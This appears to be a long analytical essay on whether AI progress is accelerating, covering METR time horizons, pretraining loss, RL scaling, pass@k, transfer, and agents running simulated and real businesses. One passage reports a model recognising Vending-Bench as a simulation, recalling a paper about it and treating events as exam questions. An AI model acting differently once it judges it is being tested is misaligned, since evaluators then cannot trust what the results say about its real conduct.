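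A single line through all the recent models could still confuse a jump with a change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new line, and found that the data points fit well if the new line is 1.63 times as steep as the old one. That would raise the rate from 13.6 points a year to about 22. The difference between 22 and 29 is 7 points over a year, or six months of progress at the old rate. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone doesn't fit. But the chart has few data points, and because of Anthropic's redactions outsiders can't choose between the two versions with much confidence.

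### A second break in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a bent line to OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other reasonable fits put the speedup between 4 and 10 times.

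The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then sped up in early 2026 by fixing the problem, applying the research it had accumulated and using chips it already had. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent rate. Loss fell by about 0.07 in the slow years and 0.12 in the nine months after progress sped up, which averages about 0.05 a year. That average is more than twice the rate in the slow years and a third of the recent rate.

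Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup was less clear, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

Ord suspects that the break in OpenAI's curve is an artefact. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov's finding that the type of text made little difference counts against this explanation, though only for open-weight models.

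Whatever its cause, the break has not yet appeared in the ECI or the MCI. A forecaster who expected capability to follow pretraining loss would have predicted a visible acceleration by now. Gains from post-training may have slowed as pretraining recovered, keeping the overall pace of progress steady, much as Greenblatt's argument about trends implies. The indexes may also be too coarse to show a few months of faster progress.

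### A measurement that would separate the causes

Ivanov's equation needs one more term to distinguish longer answers from better training:

score = a − b × log-perplexity + c × log(output length) + d × release date

Here b captures better pretraining and c captures inference scaling. The term d is how much models would improve each year if pretraining quality and answer length stayed the same, and that gain would come from RL and other post-training. Researchers could estimate this now for open-weight models by testing each one at several fixed output lengths.

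The effects of RL and longer answers depend on each other, so an experiment would measure them better than a fitted equation. A lab could take an old and a new pretrained model, train one copy of each with its old RL method and another with its new one, and test all four models with short and long answers. The eight scores would show how much each change adds with the other two held fixed, and how much appears only in combination. The tests should include work that the RL didn't cover, and the lab should report the cost of each answer as a share of what a person would charge. Only a leading lab could run this at the scale that matters, because outsiders don't have the necessary pretrained models and RL methods.

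## How far reinforcement learning can be scaled

Labs got their gains from RL with little extra compute because they started with almost no RL. If RL takes 1% of a lab's training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. If RL already takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. How long RL can keep driving progress therefore depends on its current share of training compute and on how much each further increase improves capabilities.

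### The catch-up argument

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argued in 2025 that the rapid growth in RL compute could not last long. OpenAI had trained o3 with 10 times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly counts only the RL stage, and released it four months after o1. At that pace, RL would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4-fold a year, and reasoning models might improve more slowly too.

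Suppose RL starts at 1% of training compute and grows 10-fold a year, while the total grows 4-fold.

| Year | Total training compute | RL compute | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 100 | 6% |
| 3 | 6,400 | 1,000 | 16% |
| 4 | 25,600 | 10,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 102,400 | 100,000 | 98% |

To increase RL tenfold again in the fifth year, the lab would have to cut pretraining from 15,600 units to 2,400. If it instead holds RL at half of the total, RL grows about fivefold that year and fourfold in every later year. If each tenfold increase in RL adds the same amount of capability, fourfold growth adds about 60% as much per year as tenfold growth did (log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.60).

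The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. In this example, RL takes a little over four years to reach half of training compute. If total training compute stayed flat, it would take about 20 months. If RL compute grew 10-fold every four months, as it did from o1 to o3, it would take less than nine months, even with the total growing 4-fold a year.

RL's starting share is also uncertain. Epoch AI put the RL for DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give only 3.75% for R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained without worked solutions, which took 100,000 hours of chip time. The lower figure looks more reliable. Chips of that generation can do roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, depending on the precision, and training runs usually achieve 30 to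 40% of that. So 100,000 hours comes to between 1 and 3 × 10²³ FLOP, at most half of Epoch's estimate. (The finished R1 had some additional RL, so the two figures don't cover quite the same training.)

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. In October, Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that labs had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind xAI, and expected at most one more tenfold increase at low cost.

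Labs have published little since then about RL's share of training compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows how that model improved with more RL steps, but not how much of its training compute those steps used. Epoch AI considers the public figures on post-training compute too sparse to work out a growth trend. Nobody outside the labs can therefore say with confidence whether the rapid catch-up is over.

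### The predicted slowdown

The catch-up argument led to a testable forecast in early 2026, when METR's time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year. The forecast was that growth would probably slow during 2026 and return by 2027 to the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or a little over 3-fold a year. Even after growth slowed, horizons would remain about 10 times as long as on the old trend if they had doubled twice as often for two years.

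The slowdown has not appeared so far. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the best time horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about 8.6 hours by early April 2026. The highest estimate that month was roughly twice that, though it is unreliable. The ECI also kept rising at its faster pace until at least June, and METR's November assessment found faster progress at Anthropic.

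The forecast could still come true in 2027. The results also don't show that RL itself kept growing at its earlier pace. OpenAI's pretraining started to improve much faster in early 2026, which could have hidden a slowdown in RL. The forecast's main mistake may turn out to be the assumption that nothing else would speed up when RL slowed down.

### Curves that flatten

A lab can run short of compute for RL long before RL stops working. To find out how results depend on compute, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments. Most of these runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave it 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the pass rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

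pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used for RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises in the middle. Suppose R₀ is 0.20, A is 0.61, B is 2 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 0.53 at 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.59 at 8,000 and 0.60 at 16,000. The first doubling adds about 6 percentage points and the second about 2.

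Some changes to training raised the ceiling, A. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function, the formula that turns scores into changes to the weights, also raised it substantially. Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but eventually raised the pass rate, and so did larger batches of problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

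Other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. One example was keeping the chips that produce rollouts busy while other chips update the weights. Rescaling advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group made little difference to the ceiling or to how fast the model approached it.

The distinction isn't clear-cut, because the effect of a change depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved in most tests. The more precise arithmetic, which had helped so much before, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Many ceiling-raising discoveries may therefore fix the same problem, so a lab can't expect their gains to add up.

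A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted its results up to 100,000. But this was only one doubling of compute, and the ceiling applied to one model practising the same problems repeatedly. If a lab keeps adding new problems or starts from a better pretrained model, its results will follow a different curve. The pass rate in any successful run must also flatten eventually because it can't exceed 100%, even if the model could go on to learn harder problems.

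The early part of a training run may not show whether gains will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps, and both usually fitted very well. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off as the S-curve predicted.

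Meta also reports straight-line gains on Muse Spark's training problems, and smooth improvement on problems the model had not seen. These results are some evidence that RL will keep scaling, but the straight line may be the middle of an S-curve that later flattens. Meta also measured RL in steps, and later steps may use more compute if the model's rollouts get longer.

How a lab allocates its RL compute also matters. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of rollouts per problem increases with the compute budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model and the problems. A lab that increased its compute but kept the same number of rollouts per problem could mistake poor allocation for a limit of RL.

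### Pretraining changes what RL can achieve

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining and post-training together in chess, where even small models can play reasonably well and a program can check each move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move in the solution right.

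Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games generally improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

The best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, according to the fitted formula. If similar shares were best at frontier labs, rapid catch-up would end sooner than in the example above, where RL grew to half of the total. RL would reach 25% about nine months before it reached 50%.

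Frontier labs may want to devote a larger share of compute to RL than these chess models needed. A commenter under *How well does RL scale?*, a forum copy of Ord's essay, argued that RL might eventually take 70% of compute because it teaches skills that models can't learn from existing text. Human chess games show the skills needed for chess puzzles, but the web contains few complete records of someone doing a long office task.

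### How much a model learns from each attempt

RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does, which Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers as a reason to expect poor returns from it. He estimated that a token of pretraining text gives the model at most about 16 bits of new information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts most text well. In RL, a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit for a whole answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, so at that length the score provides less than 0.0001 bits per token.

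Longer tasks reduce how much a model can learn per token it generates. Ord guessed that o3 generated about a million tokens per attempt on METR's software tasks. Training on such tasks would give it at most a millionth of a bit per token, 3 million times less than late pretraining does. The problem should grow as agents improve, because better agents can attempt longer tasks.

As Ord points out, these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they don't measure how useful the information is. Much of what a model can learn from web text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, but whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant. Graders that give partial credit can also provide more than one bit per attempt.

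In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord looked for the inefficiency in OpenAI's charts. Letting o1 use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate fairly well, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold.

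Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Published estimates suggest that getting the same improvement by using more compute to answer questions takes about 1,000 times as much. If RL needs twice as many factors of 10, six instead of three, the same improvement would take a million times as much RL compute. Starting from Grok 4's level, that would mean about a million times the total training compute, which no lab could afford.

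One reader found a gap between Ord's two arguments. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to convey the same information, the whole curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic scale but would not become flatter. The slope would fall only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Ord agreed, and suggested that longer rollouts could have that effect. In DeepSeek's experiment, responses grew roughly steadily from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If the cost of each step rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken, then

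total compute ∝ steps², so log(steps) = ½ × log(total compute) + a constant

A lab with 100 times the compute could then run only 10 times as many steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. That explains part of the gap between RL and pretraining, since Ord's comparison implies that RL needs three times as many factors of 10 in compute. The reader guessed that it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many. On that estimate, RL could match a 100-fold increase in pretraining with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute. This would still be expensive, but much less so than the millionfold increase that Ord's comparison implies.

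Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the charts. OpenAI removed the numbers from o1's compute axis, and there are only a few points from which to estimate a slope. The slope also depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used far less compute than o1 or o3, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so its early models may be a poor guide to how much later ones can gain.

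Other readers objected that RL raises the highest level a model can reach by thinking longer. A version of Grok 4 without RL probably couldn't match the finished model even with 100 times as much compute per answer. Ord accepts that RL lets models make good use of long answers, but stresses that customers then have to pay for them. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year.

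Ord's 10,000-fold figure reasonably summarizes how two early models did on one mathematics competition, but it is weak evidence about the RL that labs do now. The problem with long rollouts is harder to dismiss because it applies to any method that scores a rollout only once, at the end, and labs increasingly want to train on long tasks.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL would also have a lower ceiling if it could only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this by giving a model k attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once, a measure called pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its benchmark score is the average of this chance over all problems.

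Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. It scores 5% with one attempt per problem and 96% with 64. After RL, it solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others. It now scores 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 64. Its first-attempt score is nine times as high, but it can solve only half as many problems.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but the pretrained models they came from matched or beat them when both had many attempts. They concluded that RL mostly makes more likely the kinds of reasoning that the pretrained model already tends to produce. If they are right, pretraining would be the better investment for labs that want new abilities.

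Liu and colleagues replied the same year with ProRL (prolonged RL). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, the longer training uncovered problem-solving methods beyond the original model's abilities. On this view, short training runs on familiar mathematics understate what RL can do.

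Cheng and colleagues found both results in 2026 when they compared models before and after RL with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. RL most often raised the score on the first attempt and lowered the score with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

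Across 240 questions, with 16 responses from each model per question, RL reduced the average number of different approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's responses to that question. In one programming problem, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's 16 responses used a faster binary search.

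The original model may already have used binary search on that problem occasionally, since an approach it uses once in 1,000 attempts would usually be missing from a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise pass@k just by making rare approaches more common. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 1 in 100, success within 1,024 attempts is almost certain.

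Lucky guesses can also make a pretrained model look more capable than it is when it gets many attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues found that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison.

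The chess experiments avoid much of this difficulty because Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why the larger models' scores with 16 attempts hardly improved.

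Meta's results for Muse Spark are more favourable, since the model's score with 16 attempts rose along with its first-attempt score. However, Meta measured this on the training problems, and 16 attempts are too few to show whether the model lost rarer abilities.

The difference between a rare ability and a new one matters little to a user, who can't do much with a method that works once in 10,000 attempts. It matters more to a lab deciding how to train, because RL can't strengthen an approach that never appears in a successful rollout. To get such an ability, the lab must first make it more likely through pretraining, worked examples or easier tasks that build up to it.

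### What would show a ceiling

A flat RL curve could mean that the model has exhausted its training problems or that the recipe is poor. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a plateau at 0.52 came partly from imprecise arithmetic. To show a general ceiling, a lab would have to increase RL compute at least tenfold, keep supplying new tasks of suitable difficulty, and see scores on unseen tasks level off well below 100%. The plateau would also have to persist with better recipes and longer rollouts.

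Repeating the experiment with a better pretrained model would help identify the cause. If the plateau rose, pretraining would be at least part of the limit. If it didn't, the problem would more likely be the RL method or the graders. Measuring pass@k would also help, because a rising pass@k with a flat first-attempt score would mean the model was still finding solutions but not yet producing them reliably on the first attempt.

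Outsiders could learn something about how RL scales by comparing two models with the same pretraining and very different amounts of RL. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were such a pair, and o3, which had about 10 times as much RL, was much better. If a later pair showed little improvement at equal answer lengths, RL would be reaching diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in RL still helped as much as before but took a lab 20 months instead of four, the slowdown would be due to the cost of compute.

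## Whether gains spread beyond tasks that are easy to check

Even if labs can keep scaling RL, it may continue to improve performance mainly on the work that is easiest to train on, which is mathematics and programming. These subjects also dominate the measures that show faster progress since 2024 (WeirdML, the exception, tests work that recent RL has probably neglected). A forecaster who expects a general jump in capability has to assume that skill in these subjects spreads to work no program can score, such as managing a project or deciding what a shop should sell.

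### Two benefits of an easy check

If a task has an easy, reliable check, the lab can use it as the grader for RL during training. The finished model can also run the same kind of check when doing a task, to find and fix its mistakes before submitting its work. Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in April 2026 that his earlier forecasts had not properly accounted for both uses.

The benefit during the job can be enormous if the job is long. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If it can't detect errors, its chance of getting the whole project right is

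0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose a test catches every error and the model can make up to three attempts at each step. A step then fails only if all three attempts fail, and the chance for the project is

(1 − 0.05³)^100 ≈ 98.8%

The model is no better at a single attempt. If the test misses a fifth of the errors, the chance of success drops to about 35%, so the test has to be reliable as well as easy to run. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a step will often misunderstand it again.

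Greenblatt thinks models lose more from being unable to check their own work than from a lack of checks in training. For example, a lab can score a model's guess about how an old experiment turned out, because the lab has the result, but the model can't test its guess while answering. He believes models do much worse on tasks like this than on software they can test, and only somewhat worse still when the lab has no easy check either. If he is right, part of the advantage in software will spread to other kinds of work only where somebody finds an easy way for models to test that work, even if training improves.

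### Months of software work

Greenblatt estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of 4, and thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so a factor of 20 gives about 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's own range for March 2026 was one month to several years, if the AI could spend about as much as a person would cost.

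These figures come from demonstrations and Greenblatt's own trials rather than a benchmark. In one demonstration, Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, almost entirely by itself. For his trials, Greenblatt built scaffolding to coordinate many AI agents and had them work on two software projects, each large enough to take a person years. He judged that they completed between 3 and 12 months of useful work. One program came close to beating a large closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

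Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents on goals, metrics and infrastructure, and he had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to keep going when they stopped too soon. Their code was also low quality. He didn't name the projects, so other researchers can't repeat the trials or check his estimate of how long the work would take a human. He thought the horizon was much shorter at 90% reliability.

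The agents did worse when progress required ideas. In one trial they tried to improve a piece of AI research that experts had already optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days, or perhaps a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were often idle while experiments ran.

### Easy to check, or easy to divide

Another possible explanation for the 20-fold gap is that large software projects are easy to divide. A program that takes a person two years to write may consist of 500 fairly separate one-day jobs. An agent that can do each job can eventually finish the program, even if it couldn't solve a single problem that takes a person a month of thought. Greenblatt partly agrees, noting that a lot of software is a large number of different things that somebody has to do. He expects agents to have more trouble with programs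 that run across many computers or depend on sophisticated algorithms, because these are harder to build a piece at a time.

The 100-step example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Dividing a project gives the model steps it can manage, but errors still accumulate if it can't check each step. Researchers could learn more from tasks that have only one of the two properties. A proof that depends on one difficult idea may be easy to check but impossible to divide. No program can test the quality of a long market report, though the report is easy to divide into chapters. If agents did nearly as well on long reports as on long programs, ease of division would be the better explanation.

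A simpler possibility is that METR's scaffolding limited the models' performance. Greenblatt thinks scaffolding that has a model write tests and then work towards passing them might make a moderately large difference. But he attributes most of the gap to METR's tasks being harder to check and to make step-by-step progress on.

### Simulated and real businesses

Running a business is an example of work with slow and ambiguous feedback. Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The final bank balance is easy to score, but the model may not find out for months whether a decision was good.

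GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much. 80,000 Hours cautions that the best strategy is rather odd, since it involves haggling with suppliers until stock is almost free and selling only high-margin items such as family-size bags of Doritos. A sensible person would first work out how to win the game, which the models mostly fail to do.

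Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, though the difference is within the margin of error. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It identified the test and recalled a paper describing how the simulation works. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. A low score from a model that has identified the test as a simulation is weak evidence of how it would run a real business.

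Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents hired staff, dealt with permits and ordered stock, while people did the physical work. By July 2026 the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three, mostly because of rent. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was still losing money in September. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

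Some of the agents' mistakes look like failures of memory rather than judgement. The café's agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Andon Labs employee told reporters the agent forgets earlier orders once they fall outside its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The shop's agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten its own staff policy. Better record-keeping might fix such mistakes without improving the agents' business sense.

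Neither business was compared with one run by people with the same money and location, and most new cafés eventually close anyway. The same caution applies to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models invent businesses and run them for real. By early December 2026, 15 of these businesses had together made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. That is a poor start, but new businesses often lose money at first.

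### Office and freelance work

AA-Briefcase, launched in mid-2026, gives a model a month's worth of work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. The model has to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance the demands of different people. 80,000 Hours reports that even the leading model, Claude Fable, completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time, although models did many of the individual parts well.

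All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partial success, so a model that meets most of a task's requirements can still score near zero. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. If it met each one 95% of the time, it would meet all 20 36% of the time. A fairly ordinary improvement in reliability can therefore produce a large rise in the score.

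Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen by about that much. The index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a best score of 41.3%, for Fable 5.2. This is the strongest evidence that recent gains reach well beyond tasks with automatic tests. However, a freelance project usually has a brief and a finished product, so it is much more clearly defined than running a company.

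GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same results, half of Fable 5.2's score, even though Astra came first on the vending-machine test and Fable 5.2 came 12th. So "messy work" doesn't seem to be one skill that improves at a uniform rate.

### Whether the gap is closing

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, self-contained tasks from 44 professions | AI beat the human answer about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Over 95% (mid-2026) |
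| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | About $1,000 (mid-2025) | $15,515 (September 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | None | About 3% of tasks fully completed (mid-2026) |

Models have clearly improved at messy work, but these scores don't show whether the gap with their performance on tidier work is narrowing. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold in 13 months. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of clearly specified office tasks, they rose at least 28-fold in roughly nine months, ignoring ties. By this measure, models improved a little faster at the tidier work. But a given gain in capability doesn't change the odds equally on every test, and the later GDPval scores came from AI graders, while the original ones came from people.

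Forecasts based on the vending-machine results depend heavily on whether growth is assumed to be linear or exponential. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the best scores, which rise by $822 a month. At that rate, the best score would take almost five years to rise from $15,515 to the human estimate of $63,000. But the best score also rose about tenfold in a year, from roughly $1,000 to $10,000, and at that rate models would reach the human estimate in about seven months. The straight line has fitted well so far, which favours the longer forecast, but the data cover too short a period to settle the question.

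In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They cite early results from CRUX, their series of open-ended evaluations, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. These results are good evidence of a gap, but one round of rejections can't show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models, which could show whether it is.

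Greenblatt's comparisons suggest that AI may have improved faster on easily checked software than on other tasks, while its progress on ordinary work kept pace with its progress on METR's tasks. He found that the time horizon on easily checked software had moved much further ahead of METR's measure than he expected. The horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was only 2 or 3 times shorter than METR's, and that gap didn't seem to be growing quickly.

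Error correction could also widen the gap between easily checked tasks and messy ones, even if progress on the messy ones doesn't slow. Once an agent can reliably notice and repair its mistakes, longer projects are only slightly harder, so its time horizon can grow very quickly. Greenblatt thinks this has already begun on easily checked software.

The gap between checkable and messy work can widen in hours even if the ratio stays the same. Suppose the time horizon is 20 hours on checkable work and 1 hour on messy work, and both double every four months. Messy work stays about 17 months behind, because 20-fold growth takes 4.3 doublings, but the difference grows from 19 hours to 152 in a year. 80,000 Hours concludes that no existing evaluation can properly compare the two rates of improvement. The safest conclusion is that AI is improving at both kinds of work and that nobody has shown the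 gap to be closing.

### What bespoke training suggests about general ability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the way labs train models is evidence that the models can't yet learn on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that labs pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, while people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that either models will soon learn such things on the job, which would make this training pointless, or AI that can do most jobs is not close. Beren Millidge drew a similar conclusion from how much labs spend on expert answers, comparing the practice to older systems that relied on experts to program their knowledge directly.

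Patel's main example is a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that a worker can learn how one lab prepares its slides, then learn the next small task, without anybody building a new training program each time. He thinks most jobs involve so many judgements like this, and the judgements change so often, that no fixed list of skills could cover a whole job.

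Teaching a common skill once and copying it to every user might still be more efficient. Patel accepts this for browsers and other widely used tools, but thinks people underestimate how much knowledge is specific to one company. His inference from the labs' spending is also weaker than it looks, because a lab would have good commercial reasons to improve its next model at Excel even if it expected a much better learner to arrive a few years later.

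Events since Patel's essay show that AI capability can jump before models learn as people do, though they don't refute his claim about whole jobs. 80,000 Hours saw no clear progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, before coding agents suddenly became useful at the end of 2025. It attributes the change to models becoming less likely to fail at each step, until people saved time by giving them well-specified tasks.

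Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, offer a different explanation for uneven ability. They argue that training gives models too little information about skills such as monitoring one's own thinking, switching between approaches and learning throughout life, because these are hard to infer from behaviour alone. On this view, buying more of the usual environments won't help much. Labs would need data that reveal the missing skills, which the paper proposes collecting from neuroscience. The researchers also say current benchmarks hardly measure these skills, so progress on them would be easy to miss.

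Mechanize's founders are among those who hold the opposite view, that labs haven't yet trained on enough variety. A reader of Patel's essay applied this view to learning on the job, suggesting that after RL in enough varied environments, an agent might learn a company's habits by taking notes and consulting them, without any change to its weights.

The same reader argued that AI could learn new jobs quickly even if it remained an inefficient learner. If a model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it at work while other agents built the training environments. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for a skill such as winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

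### Experiments on transfer

In Asterisk's 2025 discussion *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked whether training on games, code and other simulations could improve models in areas where data is harder to collect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and one of Kapoor's co-authors, agreed that this was what to watch for. He expected models to learn to handle many unusual cases only by working inside real organisations, which would limit how fast they could improve.

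Experiments in 2026 found transfer between different kinds of work that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone more than doubled a model's first-attempt success on BoxNet, though the task remained very hard for the model. Sancaktar and colleagues found that varied coding problems helped with mathematics. Both results slightly favour the second reading, but neither experiment tested work that needs a person's judgement to assess.

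Mercor's experiment with Qwen3.5 is closer to office work. But Mercor tested the model on the same general kind of task the model was trained on, so the improvement mainly shows that tailored training works. Greenblatt guesses that judgement currently transfers poorly. He thinks it improves mostly through pretraining or RL in the same area, which would explain why it lags in areas where labs do little RL.

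### A comparison that could settle it

A lab could test the two readings by training several copies of one pretrained model with equal amounts of RL compute. Some copies would train on 10, 100 or 1,000 different kinds of checkable environment. Another copy would train directly on a messy kind of work, such as planning product launches, with experts scoring its attempts. The lab would then test every copy on new launch plans and calculate

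transfer = gain from training on other work / gain from training directly on launch planning

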